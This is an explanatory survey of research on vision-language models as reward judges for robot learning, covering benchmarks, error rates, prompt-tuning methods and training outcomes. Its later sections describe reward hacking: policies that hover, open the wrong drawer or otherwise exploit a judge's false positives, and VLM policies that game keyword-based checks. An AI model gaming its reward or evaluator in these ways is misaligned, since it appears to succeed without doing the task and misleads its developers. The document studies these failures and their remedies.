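| Instruction | Conditions that it leaves out |
|---|---|
| Stack one block on another | The stack stays upright for a short time |
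| Open the book cover | The cover passes a set angle and is still open at the end |
| Transfer some peanuts to the bowl | A minimum amount reaches the bowl, and most of what the robot moved is not spilled |
| Draw a complete circle | The curve lies inside a designated region, and a small gap is allowed |

A VLM that accepts a neat circle outside the region has not misread the video, because nothing in the instruction mentions a region.

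Even ordinary words such as "left" and "right" can need a convention. For *RoboReward*, a benchmark of robot videos, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) told their labelling model to read them from the robot's base, or from the camera if the base was out of view. A judge that receives only the words "put the cup to the left of the plate" has to guess which viewpoint is meant. Rewording an instruction can also change the reward, even when the meaning stays the same. *RoboJev* (2026), which presents an open VLM judge for robots, cites a benchmark of this "paraphrase fragility", in which the same robot behaviour gets contradictory rewards. This is misgeneralisation, since a person would recognise the two wordings as equivalent.

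### What the frames leave out

The VLM also sees only part of what happened. Guo and colleagues reduced each video to 16 frames, so in a 20-second attempt more than a second passes between frames, long enough for a gripper to slip and recover. PLARE gave its VLM three frames per clip. A single camera angle can also mislead a VLM, as it misled the people who approved of the robot hand in front of the ball.

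In VLAW, Guo and colleagues saved robot time by having the VLM judge many attempts generated by a world model, a network they trained to produce video of what would follow from the robot's actions. If the world model wrongly shows a success, the VLM can judge the video correctly and still reward a failure. Guo and colleagues checked the world model by replaying recorded actions in it, including 20 clips in which the real robot had failed. A world model trained further on expert demonstrations showed a success in 11 of those 20. After they added the robot's own attempts to the training data, it showed a success in only 1.

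### How RoboReward makes failures out of successes

To measure how often VLMs misjudge what they can see, researchers need videos of failures, and robot datasets contain few. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues drew on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million demonstrations from many laboratories, almost all of them successful. They gave each successful video a score of 5 on this scale:

| Score | Final state |
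|---|---|
| 1 | No change relevant to the goal |
| 2 | A small but insufficient change |
| 3 | Good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements unmet |
| 4 | Correct except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement met |

Two methods then produced lower-scoring examples. One keeps the video and changes the instruction. If a robot puts a pepper in a pot, the same video counts as partial progress for "place pepper in the shelf" and as no success for "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, described the video and planned how it could fall short of a new instruction at each score. A small language model wrote the new instructions, and GPT-5 mini checked the results and rejected inconsistent ones. The other method keeps the instruction and cuts the video off before the robot finishes.

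These methods deal with features that always occur together. If every video from a certain kitchen has a score of 5, a model can learn to predict the score by recognising the kitchen. Once the same video appears with several instructions and scores, the scene alone no longer predicts the score. Cutting videos short pairs the same instruction with different scores, so the instruction alone no longer predicts the score either.

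A 4-billion-parameter VLM had an average error of 1.03 points on the benchmark before any tuning. Tuning it without the manufactured failures raised the error to 1.45, probably because nearly every scene in the training data then had a perfect score. Tuning with changed instructions but no shortened videos gave an error of 1.08, and tuning with both gave 0.85.

However, the manufactured failures only show a robot competently doing something else or stopping early, not a gripper missing an object. Genuine failures came from RoboArena, where people score robot policies on tasks they set themselves. On the RoboArena videos, the model did about equally well when tuned with and without the manufactured failures (errors of 0.81 and 0.80).

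The full dataset has 54,135 examples, of which 45,072 are for training. For the test set, a person checked each example and discarded any whose score the video didn't justify, which left 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. Each example had only one checker, who also saw GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the score. Because the automatic filter was instructed to reject videos in which the outcome wasn't visible, the benchmark measures misgeneralisation much more than errors caused by bad camera angles. Both problems would affect a VLM in ordinary use.

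### The ranking of 22 models

Each model watched the episodes and predicted a score from 1 to 5. The measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted score $\hat r_i$ and the correct one $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i|$$

The team also tuned two open VLMs from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL family on the training set and called the results RoboReward 4B and 8B, after their sizes in billions of parameters. These are some of the results:

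| Rank | Model | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B, untuned | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

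The introduction to *RoboReward* mistakenly swaps the ranks of the 4B and 8B models. The results table puts the 8B model first and the 4B model fourth.

If the five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, and guessing at random would give an error of 1.6. On that assumption, the weakest model did about as well as random guessing, and GPT-5's error was only about a third lower than that of always answering 3.

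The overall figure averages 23 groups of videos equally, so RoboArena determines only 4 per cent of the result despite supplying 35 per cent of the episodes. Weighting every episode equally would widen the gap between RoboReward 8B and GPT-5 mini, giving them errors of about 0.70 and about 0.76. Tuning lowered the 8B model's error by only 0.08 on RoboArena, compared with 0.23 on the other groups, where the failures were manufactured in the same way as those in its training data.

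GPT-5 mini's second place calls for some caution because the model helped to write and filter the labels. Familiarity with those labels can't fully explain why it beat the larger GPT-5 and two later versions, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because it also beat all three on RoboArena, where people gave the scores.

Average error also doesn't distinguish mild mistakes from serious ones. A judge that scored five episodes perfectly and gave 5 to a complete failure in the sixth would have an average error of 0.67, about the same as the best model in the ranking. A judge that was one point off in two of every three episodes would have the same average error, although a policy could learn far worse behaviour from the first judge.

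The newest models in this ranking date from December 2025, so later models may do better. *FailBench* (2026) is a more recent test of how reliably VLMs judge robot success.

### Familiar arms and unfamiliar tasks

No model was good everywhere. The table shows average errors for some groups of videos, with the arm in brackets:

| Task | RoboReward 8B | Qwen3-VL 8B, untuned | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
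|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing (xArm) | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Reaching, pushing and picking (xArm) | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Handling a towel (two xArms) | 1.39 | 1.09 | 1.59 | 1.79 | 2.07 |
| Moving objects without grasping them (Franka) | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 1.49 | 1.21 |
| Setting a table or making coffee (Franka) | 1.20 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

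The type of robot explains little of the variation in error by itself, since Gemini 3 Pro's error was five times as large on one set of Franka videos as on another. The tasks also differ in what a judge has to notice. It is easy to see whether a cup is on the table, but harder to see that an object pushed into position is a few degrees from its target. A crumpled towel can be partly unfolded in many ways. Camera position also varies between the groups of videos, so the benchmark can't isolate any one cause.

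Tuning made the 8B model worse on three groups, including the towel and table-setting videos, which had only 161 and 167 training examples. But its error fell from 1.42 to 0.49 on a group with 97 examples, so a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the worse results. Tuning also more than tripled the 4B model's error on the table-setting videos, from 0.60 to 1.93, so a developer working with that robot would have done better not to tune the VLM.

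### Three wrong verdicts

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained on robot data and designed partly to estimate progress on tasks. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues examined three of its mistakes on a real robot arm and asked it to describe each video in detail:

| Task | What happened | Score | What the description contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull the drawer out | The gripper came down beside the handle and the drawer stayed shut | 5 | The fingers closed around the handle and pulled |
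| Pull the drawer out | The drawer opened | 2 | The gripper was still approaching the handle |
| Move a toy monkey on top of a towel | The gripper still held the monkey above the towel | 5 | The gripper placed the monkey on the towel |

In each case the model recognised the objects and the purpose of the movement. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues suggest that in the shut-drawer case, the model inferred a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. That would be a familiar kind of misgeneralisation. In most videos where a gripper approaches a handle, the gripper then grasps it, so a model can usually predict the ending without checking.

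The descriptions are only suggestive evidence of how the model arrived at the scores, because it wrote them in answer to a separate question.

The monkey case is harder to classify. The researchers call the toy "obviously hovering" in one place and the final frame ambiguous in another. If a person couldn't tell from that frame whether the robot had let go, the error is partly due to the camera. The instruction is also unclear about whether the robot has to let go. Under the rules for making the benchmark, judges could treat holding on at the end as a minor fault and give a 4. But the description reported a release that the video didn't clearly show, and rewording the task would not correct that.

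### From lower error to better policies

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tested whether a VLM's accuracy matters for learning in three simulated robot-arm tasks. They tuned a VLM on correct scores from the simulator, saved copies at different stages of its training, and trained policies on the verdicts of each copy and of the untuned model. The correlation between a model's accuracy on held-out episodes and the success of the resulting policy was 0.83, so accuracy accounts for roughly two-thirds of the variation in success (0.83² ≈ 0.69).

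This looks more encouraging than the Nemotron-Cascade results and the earlier robot experiments, where the most accurate reward model didn't always produce the best policy, but the findings are compatible. The copies ranged from untuned to fully tuned, which makes a correlation easier to see. They were also mostly versions of one model, so they probably made similar kinds of mistakes in different amounts. Two unrelated VLMs with equal error could mislead a policy in quite different ways.

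The type of score also mattered. Policies trained on a VLM's five-level scores did nearly as well as those trained on the simulator's ground truth, while a VLM tuned to give only success or failure was a significantly worse judge. Continuous progress scores worked about as well as five levels, but people find five levels easier to apply consistently.

The team then improved a policy on a real arm, with one verdict at the end of each attempt. Training lasted 6,000 steps per task with at most 70 steps per attempt, so as few as 86 verdicts could have been enough. That makes the cost of queries almost irrelevant. The table gives success rates over 20 trials:

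| Source of reward | Move the monkey | Open the drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

The tuned model clearly did better than Gemini on the monkey task, by 10 successes to 2. It did worse than the person, by 10 successes to 15, but that difference could be chance. The person only judged success or failure, while the models gave scores from 1 to 5, so differences between the person's results and the models' may come from the type of feedback as well as the judge. The two models ranked in the same order as on the benchmark, but two models would match by chance half the time.

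Gemini made some obvious mistakes, but its verdicts were right often enough to improve the drawer policy from 10 to 45 per cent.

### Accepting only a confident yes

A developer can also make a VLM more cautious without changing its knowledge. Guo and colleagues found that their judge, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, said yes too readily. Instead of taking its answer, they read off the probability it gave to the word "yes" and counted an attempt as a success only above 0.8. They compared both rules on 40 attempts that they had labelled by hand:

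| | Direct answer | Probability above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 15 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Failures accepted (false positives) | 8 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Correct verdicts overall | 25 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| Share of accepted attempts that had succeeded | 65% | 83% |

The threshold hardly improved the judge's overall accuracy, because the judge accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. That suits this method, which trains the policy to imitate only the accepted attempts. A rejected success wastes one of the 500 videos generated per task, whereas an accepted failure trains the policy to repeat the failure. Rejecting successes would do more harm in a method that penalises rejected attempts.

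VLAW's comparison covers only forty attempts, and the paper doesn't say whether it used the VLM before or after the team tuned it on their own labels. The team's tests of what improved the policy varied the amount of generated data and the use of real data, but not the threshold, so they don't show how much the threshold helped.

At the same error rates, failures make up a larger share of the accepted attempts when successes are rare. Suppose a policy succeeds in 5 per cent of 1,000 attempts, as the real arm did with the monkey before training. Using the direct answer, the judge would accept about 34 successes and 422 failures. With the threshold, it would accept about 23 successes and 106 failures, so more than four-fifths of the accepted attempts would still be failures. A judge that works well on a moderately competent policy may therefore give poor feedback for training one that rarely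 succeeds.

A threshold also works only if the VLM's confidence is lower when its answer is wrong. If it assigns high confidence to a grasp whenever the gripper is near a handle, raising the threshold removes uncertain answers but leaves that mistake in place.

### Bringing people back

People can correct confident mistakes, and *Preference VLM* tries to use as few of their labels as possible. Its VLM is an image-text similarity model. The program adds up the similarity scores over each clip, labels the clip with the higher total as better, and trains a reward model on these labels. It then checks each label against the reward model. If the reward model gives probability $P$ to the clip that the VLM preferred, the disagreement is

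$$-\log P$$

The program keeps labels with low disagreement and reverses those with very high disagreement. With invented thresholds of 1 and 3, it would keep a label when $P$ is above 37 per cent and reverse it when $P$ is below 5 per cent. People then label a sample of the cases in between.

On five simulated tasks, policies trained this way with 1,000 human comparisons performed as well as policies trained with 2,000 by PEBBLE, the method that taught the simulated walker. Policies trained on the VLM's feedback alone achieved no meaningful success, whether its similarity scores served directly as the reward or its comparisons trained a reward model. Filtering the VLM's labels without any human labels didn't help either, because the reward model used to find the mistaken labels had been trained on them.

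The human labels also tune two small layers added to the VLM. When the researchers tuned the VLM on those labels alone, the policy's success rose at first and then declined. The labels described the clumsy behaviour of an early policy, and the VLM judged later behaviour less well. The researchers prevented this by also training the VLM to predict which action had led from one image to the next. This training needs no human labels, so it can continue on the policy's current behaviour.

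A VLM tuned on one task could also be reused for a related one. After tuning on closing a window, it matched PEBBLE on opening a window with 500 human labels for the new task, compared with PEBBLE's 2,000. These results concern similarity scores rather than prompted answers, and newer VLMs may need less correction.

### The judge as a trained reward model

RoboReward 8B is a reward model in the ordinary sense, because it learned from 45,072 labelled episodes to predict a score that a policy then tries to increase. Its labels can be wrong, its five-point scale can leave out what matters, and it can misgeneralise, as it did on the table-setting videos. The same is true of the judge that Guo and colleagues tuned on their robot's attempts. Tuning can also repair a misspecified query, because labels that consistently reject circles outside the region can teach the VLM a condition missing from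 the instruction. But the developer then depends on the labels to cover that condition, and direct querying was supposed to remove that dependence.

There is still a good case for starting with a large pretrained model. The drawer reward model in RL-VLM-F learned about drawers from only one simulated cabinet. An untuned Qwen3-VL 8B had no such narrow dataset to overfit, and its error on RoboArena's real failures was only 0.08 higher than the tuned version's. The small robot networks used joint speed or spoon position as a proxy for success partly because they had no prior knowledge. A VLM's training data includes many open drawers in many kitchens, so the VLM is less likely to associate success with the lighting in one laboratory.

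A developer can also read and edit a VLM's instructions. To require that the handle stays attached, the developer can add a sentence to the prompt, whereas a small reward model would need new labels that show broken handles. Asking the VLM to describe what happened can also expose errors, such as the grasp it wrongly reported in the shut-drawer example. The verdict can still be wrong, because a VLM can fail to follow an instruction or give a false description.

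Broad knowledge doesn't make a VLM good at judging small physical details. The mistakes above concern whether fingers have closed, whether a drawer has moved and whether a toy is resting or hovering, all details that a caption of the scene could omit. Gemini's comparisons for PLARE were right only about 72 per cent of the time on simple arm tasks. A VLM is therefore most useful where success visibly changes the scene and failure looks different from success. For other tasks, a developer can copy the 40-attempt check in VLAW with little effort, using videos from the policy about to be trained and counting false positives separately.

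## What happens when a policy is trained on the answers

How much a VLM's mistakes harm a policy depends largely on whether the policy can learn to cause them. A VLM that wrongly accepts a quarter of all failures can still train a good policy, while one that makes fewer mistakes can ruin the policy it trains.

### When wrong verdicts only slow learning

Suppose the judge gives an attempt a reward of 1 if it accepts the attempt and 0 if it doesn't. Let $p$ be the policy's true success rate. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of successes that the judge accepts, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it accepts. The average reward is then

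$$\mathbb{E}[r] = \text{TPR}\cdot p + \text{FPR}\,(1-p) = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\,p$$

If the true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) stay the same whatever the policy does, and TPR is greater than FPR, a policy that succeeds more often always earns more reward on average. With a TPR of 100 per cent and an FPR of 26.1 per cent, a policy that succeeds in 1 per cent of its attempts earns an average of 0.27 per attempt, and one that succeeds in half of them earns 0.63.

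Most rewards still go to failures. At a success rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 attempts produce 10 successes and 990 failures. The judge accepts all 10 successes but also about 258 of the failures, so only 3.7 per cent of the rewarded attempts are successes. The policy therefore needs many attempts before the advantage of succeeding can be distinguished from noise.

With a KL penalty, random errors can also lower the success rate at which training settles. If errors shrink the difference in reward between success and failure to a fifth of its original size, this has the same effect as a penalty five times as large, and the policy stays closer to its starting point.

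Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of automatic judges for language models, including programs that check mathematical answers. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of the studies, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 per cent of the questions, and the policy's accuracy on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 per cent, compared with 75.9 per cent under correct rewards. The observations in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also fit the prediction that random errors mainly affect the speed of learning. But a different language model collapsed when only 30 per cent of the rewards were reversed, which that prediction doesn't account for.

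### When the policy can choose its errors

The formula assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept any failure. Two judges could both accept every success and 26.1 per cent of the starting policy's failures. One accepts failures at random. The other accepts all the failures in which a robot arm leaves a nut hovering above its peg, which make up 26.1 per cent of the total, and no others.

A policy that always succeeds earns 1 under either judge. A policy that always hovers earns 0.26 under the random judge but 1 under the other, and hovering is easier to learn than succeeding. The two judges would have identical error rates if tested on the starting policy's attempts.

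*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this kind of difference in language models, using judges with planted errors. The damage depended mainly on how often the starting policy showed the behaviour that triggered the error, and on how well that behaviour fitted the true reward. In one experiment, the judge accepted wrong answers within a range on either side of the correct one. When it accepted wrong answers on only one side of that range, it began with fewer false positives but training went worse, apparently because the policy learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

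A developer can partly correct for random errors by estimating the rates of false positives and false negatives. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced separate corrections for the two, which improved language models' reasoning under both artificial and real errors. But a correction based on fixed rates becomes inaccurate if the policy shifts towards the failures that the judge accepts.

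### A policy that gained reward without succeeding

Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward came from an untuned 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, which judged at every time step, from the video so far, whether the robot had completed the task. This reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task in any of the five runs.

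The researchers queried the VLM at every step to show the problem clearly. A policy can then collect reward repeatedly by staying in a position that the VLM wrongly labels as success. In their other experiments, the VLM evaluated each attempt once, at the end, which is more usual.

On clips from expert demonstrations of this task, the VLM also missed nearly every success, accepting only 0.6 per cent of finished attempts but 5.3 per cent of unfinished ones. TPR minus FPR was therefore −4.7 percentage points, so even random errors at these rates would have taught the policy to avoid success.

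*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares several VLMs as the only source of reward for robots. When the rewards came from general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, policies failed mainly through reward hacking, finding behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. With SOLE-R1's own model, failures were more often due to rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

### Rewriting the question

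Gumbsch and colleagues' remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the VLM's instruction and leaves the model unchanged. It starts with a few expert demonstrations, three per task in simulation and ten on a real robot, labelled at each time step as complete or incomplete. For every step, the program makes a clip that runs from the start of the demonstration to that step, so a demonstration of 80 steps becomes 80 clips, most of them showing an unfinished task.

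A second VLM then acts as an editor. It receives the current instruction, its error rates, a labelled demonstration and five clips that the judge got wrong, and it proposes new wording. The judge tries the new instruction on all the clips, and the program keeps it if it improves the score

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{FPR}) + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}$$

Because TPR has a small weight, a false positive lowers the score far more than a missed success does. An instruction that leads the judge to reject everything scores 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, and the search rarely moves on from such an instruction once it reaches one. The researchers therefore ran 100 rounds of editing ten times, with two different editors, and kept the best instruction from all the runs.

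The rates below come from the same clips that the program used to choose the instructions:

| Task | FPR before | FPR after | TPR before | TPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

On the can and square-nut tasks, policies reached higher success rates with the new instructions even though TPR minus FPR fell, from 73.9 to 68.8 points on the can task and from 31.9 to 6.7 on the square-nut task. The improvement in success rate was greatest on the can task. This suggests that the difference between TPR and FPR does not by itself determine how quickly a policy learns.

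One explanation is that the old false positives were of a kind that a policy can exploit. Another is that there were so many of them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. To illustrate the difference in number, if 10 of 1,000 attempts at the can task succeeded, the original instruction would produce 10 deserved rewards and 258 undeserved ones. The new instruction would produce about 7 deserved rewards and no undeserved ones, if its rates held for the policy's own attempts.

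Gumbsch and colleagues also trained policies on four tasks from another simulator, with ten runs per task. Even with the true reward, the success rate peaked at around 60 to 80 per cent. Most VLM-based methods had no meaningful success. Demo2Reward raised success by up to 40 per cent and nearly matched the true reward on the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine. With a different learning algorithm on two of the tasks, Demo2Reward again did at least as well as the original instruction.

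When a real robot arm had to cover a pot with its lid, the policy trained with Demo2Reward matched the one trained on the true reward. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20 per cent higher than that of the policy trained with the original instruction. These results are averages over three runs. The "true" reward was also a stand-in, because it checked only whether the gripper had reached a target position.

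### The specialist model that didn't transfer

RoboReward 8B, the tuned VLM that ranked first on its own benchmark, produced no meaningful policies in the four simulated tasks. Gumbsch and colleagues suspected that the way they rescaled its five-point scores was the cause, so they tried the raw scores and a version that counted 4 and 5 as success. Neither led to consistent success on the two tasks they tested.

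The researchers think RoboReward may have transferred poorly from videos of real robots to simulated ones. That would be misgeneralisation caused by the tuning, since an untuned VLM of the same type and size solved some of the tasks. But the inputs also differed, as RoboReward received the full video, as in its training, while the untuned VLM received five frames. When the researchers gave the untuned VLM the full video, the policies trained on its answers also got worse.

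Policies did worse when the untuned VLM explained its verdict or saw a successful demonstration alongside the attempt. Using a model with 32 billion parameters gave no substantial improvement. Gumbsch and colleagues suspect that longer inputs make the judgement harder. They tested only two tasks, but a developer who asks for explanations to catch mistakes should check that doing so doesn't make the verdicts worse.

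### Why a tuned prompt is a feedback model

Demo2Reward fits a model to labels without training a network. The wording of the instruction takes the place of the parameters $\phi$, the labelled clips are the training data, and the score takes the place of the loss. The ten runs test about 1,000 candidate instructions on clips from only three demonstrations, so some wording can score well by chance.

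The instructions it found show how this can happen. The original task was "grasp the cover and close the box with it". Of three instructions from separate searches, two required the robot to have lifted the box off the table. One of these was a question about whether the gripper had lifted the box and whether a green dot was visible on top, with no mention of the cover. Read literally, it would reward a robot for lifting an open box.

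Policies trained with this instruction nevertheless reached similar success rates to the others. Gumbsch and colleagues observe that some instructions describe the scene as the VLM perceives it, for example by calling a blue stick a "red stick". The VLM may also have mistaken the cover for the box, in which case the error in the wording compensated for the VLM's own. This could fail if the camera or the lighting changed. Gumbsch and colleagues acknowledge that Demo2Reward could overfit if the scene looks different during policy training, and suggest using several camera angles or keeping the wording close to the original.

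The labelled clips also lack most kinds of failure. Every unfinished clip comes from an expert who is about to succeed, so an FPR of zero on these clips is little evidence that the feedback model would recognise a dropped nut or a missed grasp as a failure. Adding the policy's own failures would help, but the developer would then be collecting new labels as the policy changes, as in ordinary RLHF.

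Demo2Reward still has practical advantages over a reward model trained from scratch. It needs very few demonstrations, and a person can read the instruction and delete a condition about a green dot.

### An experiment without reward hacking

In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) trained policies on an untuned VLM's reward and saw no reward hacking. Some policies found, lifted and moved objects in a simulated house, and others opened apps on a simulated Android phone. The reward was a yes-or-no verdict, made by comparing the goal's CLIP-style similarity score with the scores of other goals.

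Let $x$ be the vector for the current image and $g_l$ the vector for the description of goal $l$. The program computes

$$P(l) = \frac{\exp(x \cdot g_l / \tau)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(x \cdot g_{l'} / \tau)}$$

where $\tau$ sets how sharply the program separates the goals and the sum covers the goal and a fixed list of alternatives. It gives a reward of 1 if $P(l)$ exceeds a threshold. Take $\tau = 0.02$, a similarity of 0.30 for the goal and nine alternatives. If the alternatives all have similarities of 0.25, $P(l)$ is 58 per cent, and if they have 0.20, it is 94 per cent. A feature that raises every similarity by the same amount cancels out, so a policy can't gain by making the image look more like a phone screen in general.

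The true reward rose along with the VLM's reward throughout training, although a systematic gap remained. Larger VLMs, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, judged recorded attempts more accurately and also produced better policies. The wording "Screenshot of [app] on Android" worked better than "Open [app]", probably because CLIP was trained on captions that describe pictures rather than on commands.

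Two features of this set-up may have discouraged hacking. An attempt ended as soon as the VLM classified it as successful, so the policy couldn't keep collecting reward from a false positive. Opening an app also changes the whole screen, which makes success easy to recognise. Baumli and colleagues didn't test whether these features reduced hacking.

They also limit their finding to "within the training budget". In the gold-model experiments, true reward rose for a while before falling, so a longer run might have ended differently. The result shows that a policy can learn useful behaviour from an untuned VLM before any hacking sets in, but it gives no estimate of how long training can continue before that happens.

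### Which kind of error does more harm

Lee and colleagues note, in discussing Gemini's wrong verdicts, that false positives can reinforce the wrong behaviour, while false negatives (successes that the judge rejects) weaken the signal. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of error in games where the true reward is very rare. They added rewards from a VLM that they had tuned on expert play. The VLM scored how closely the policy's behaviour matched written instructions for each stage.

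| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| For reaching unfamiliar situations | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| From the VLM, judging the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| From the VLM, judging changes over the attempt | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Higher scores are better in all three games. Policies trained with the VLM's rewards did worse than those trained with a simple reward for exploring or with no extra reward. In Montezuma's Revenge, the policy received rewards for falling off cliffs. Adding "do not" to an instruction or swapping two steps also left the similarity scores high.

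To test missed rewards and false positives separately, Huang and colleagues replaced the VLM's rewards with perfect ones and then added errors. One version left out the reward for a given percentage of the stages. Another gave every correct reward but also gave a small reward of 0.1 at a given percentage of places on the map. The false positives did more damage than the missed rewards.

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a map usually has many more places than stages, so the same percentage produces more false positives than false negatives. But the same imbalance occurs with real judges, since an unskilled policy fails far more often than it succeeds. Gupta and Joshi cite a fairer comparison from code generation, in which errors were random and TPR minus FPR was 0.3 in both conditions. The policy scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when false negatives dominated and 14.6 when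 false positives did, so false positives were still slightly worse.

Huang and colleagues also prove that false positives can raise an existing upper limit on how far the policy falls short of the best one, while false negatives leave that limit unchanged. They treat the extra reward as an estimate of how much reward is still to come. A higher limit doesn't necessarily mean a worse policy, so the theorem supports the experiment but isn't conclusive.

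Their remedy is to reward each stage only once, when the similarity passes a strict threshold, and to reduce the reward for instructions that the VLM often marks as fulfilled. If the VLM marks an instruction as fulfilled at 30 per cent of time steps, the reward for fulfilling it is 0.7 instead of 1. This raised the average score by 67 per cent for the single-frame VLM and 22 per cent for the other. Compared with the exploration reward alone, combining both kinds of reward gave a clear gain in Montezuma's Revenge (up to 0.279), little change in Minigrid and a much lower score in Crafter (at most 13.1).

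A judge needs to accept successful attempts as well as avoid false positives. Gumbsch and colleagues' original instruction for pulling a box with a stick produced no false positives on the demonstrations, but also no true positives. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their very difficult tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives, and that rewarding a partly correct attempt can sometimes help a policy explore.

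### When success and failure rise together

A policy can exploit a judge's mistakes while getting better at the task. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a learned model that scores robot videos. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 per cent of attempts and opened the upper drawer instead in 14.1 per cent. Training changed these figures as follows, in percentage points:

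| Source of reward | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| The simulator's record of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

A developer who watched only the success rate would have been satisfied with either visual model. Robometer would also have looked reassuringly accurate, because it scored a random success above a random failure about 85 per cent of the time. That figure fell to about 54 per cent when the failure involved the wrong drawer, but most failures were of other, more obvious kinds.

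Luo and colleagues explain the result with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which each outcome's probability grows with the exponential of its reward. Suppose successes score 0.80, wrong drawers 0.75 and other failures 0.20 (these scores are invented, but the starting shares are close to the real ones):

| Weight on the KL penalty, $\beta$ | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
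|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 1 | 25% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| 0.02 | 94% | 6% | 0% |

At first, successes and wrong-drawer outcomes both replace ordinary failures, because both score highly. The small difference between their scores begins to matter only when ordinary failures have almost gone. Real training may stop long before then, and if the feedback model scores the wrong drawer higher, further training makes the policy worse.

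As a general rule, an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher than the outcomes it can replace. Before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack one particular cube, Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict that Robometer would encourage stacking the wrong cube in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and didn't increase in the other two.

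The drawer result also held on a physical arm. Policies trained in simulation on Robometer's scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2 per cent of trials, compared with 8.3 per cent for the starting policy and 10.0 per cent for policies trained on the simulator's record.

Luo and colleagues' repair removes the visual evidence that misled the model. Before an attempt is scored, a program redraws the video so that every object not named in the instruction stays in its original place. Opening the upper drawer then no longer looks like progress. With this change, the success rate rose by 14.1 points, while the rate of opening the wrong drawer rose by only 1.9. The repair needs no labels, but it requires redrawing the scene, which is much easier in a simulator than in a real kitchen.

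### How better checks affect hacking

The policy can also be a VLM that answers questions about images. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse questions about safe and risky pictures. A much larger model from the same family, with 235 billion parameters, then judged which answers were reward hacking:

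| Reward during training | 2 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the answer only | 42.6% | 33.2% | 19.1% | 18.3% |
| Also matches keywords in a reference answer | 25.5% | 16.6% | 14.5% | 11.9% |
| Also checks for visual details by keyword | 27.7% | 20.0% | 17.2% | 14.1% |

Larger policies hacked less often, but with the simplest reward, 54.9 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter policy's answers were still worse than before training. Training itself seems to have caused some of the failures. In several settings, hacking was more common among the answers whose reward had risen than among all answers.

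The check for visual details made hacking more common at every size, since a policy can mention objects without looking carefully at the picture. On a separate task about charts, a similar check reduced hacking from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent when a VLM did the checking. Yao and colleagues conclude that extra evidence helps only if the judge can verify it reliably.

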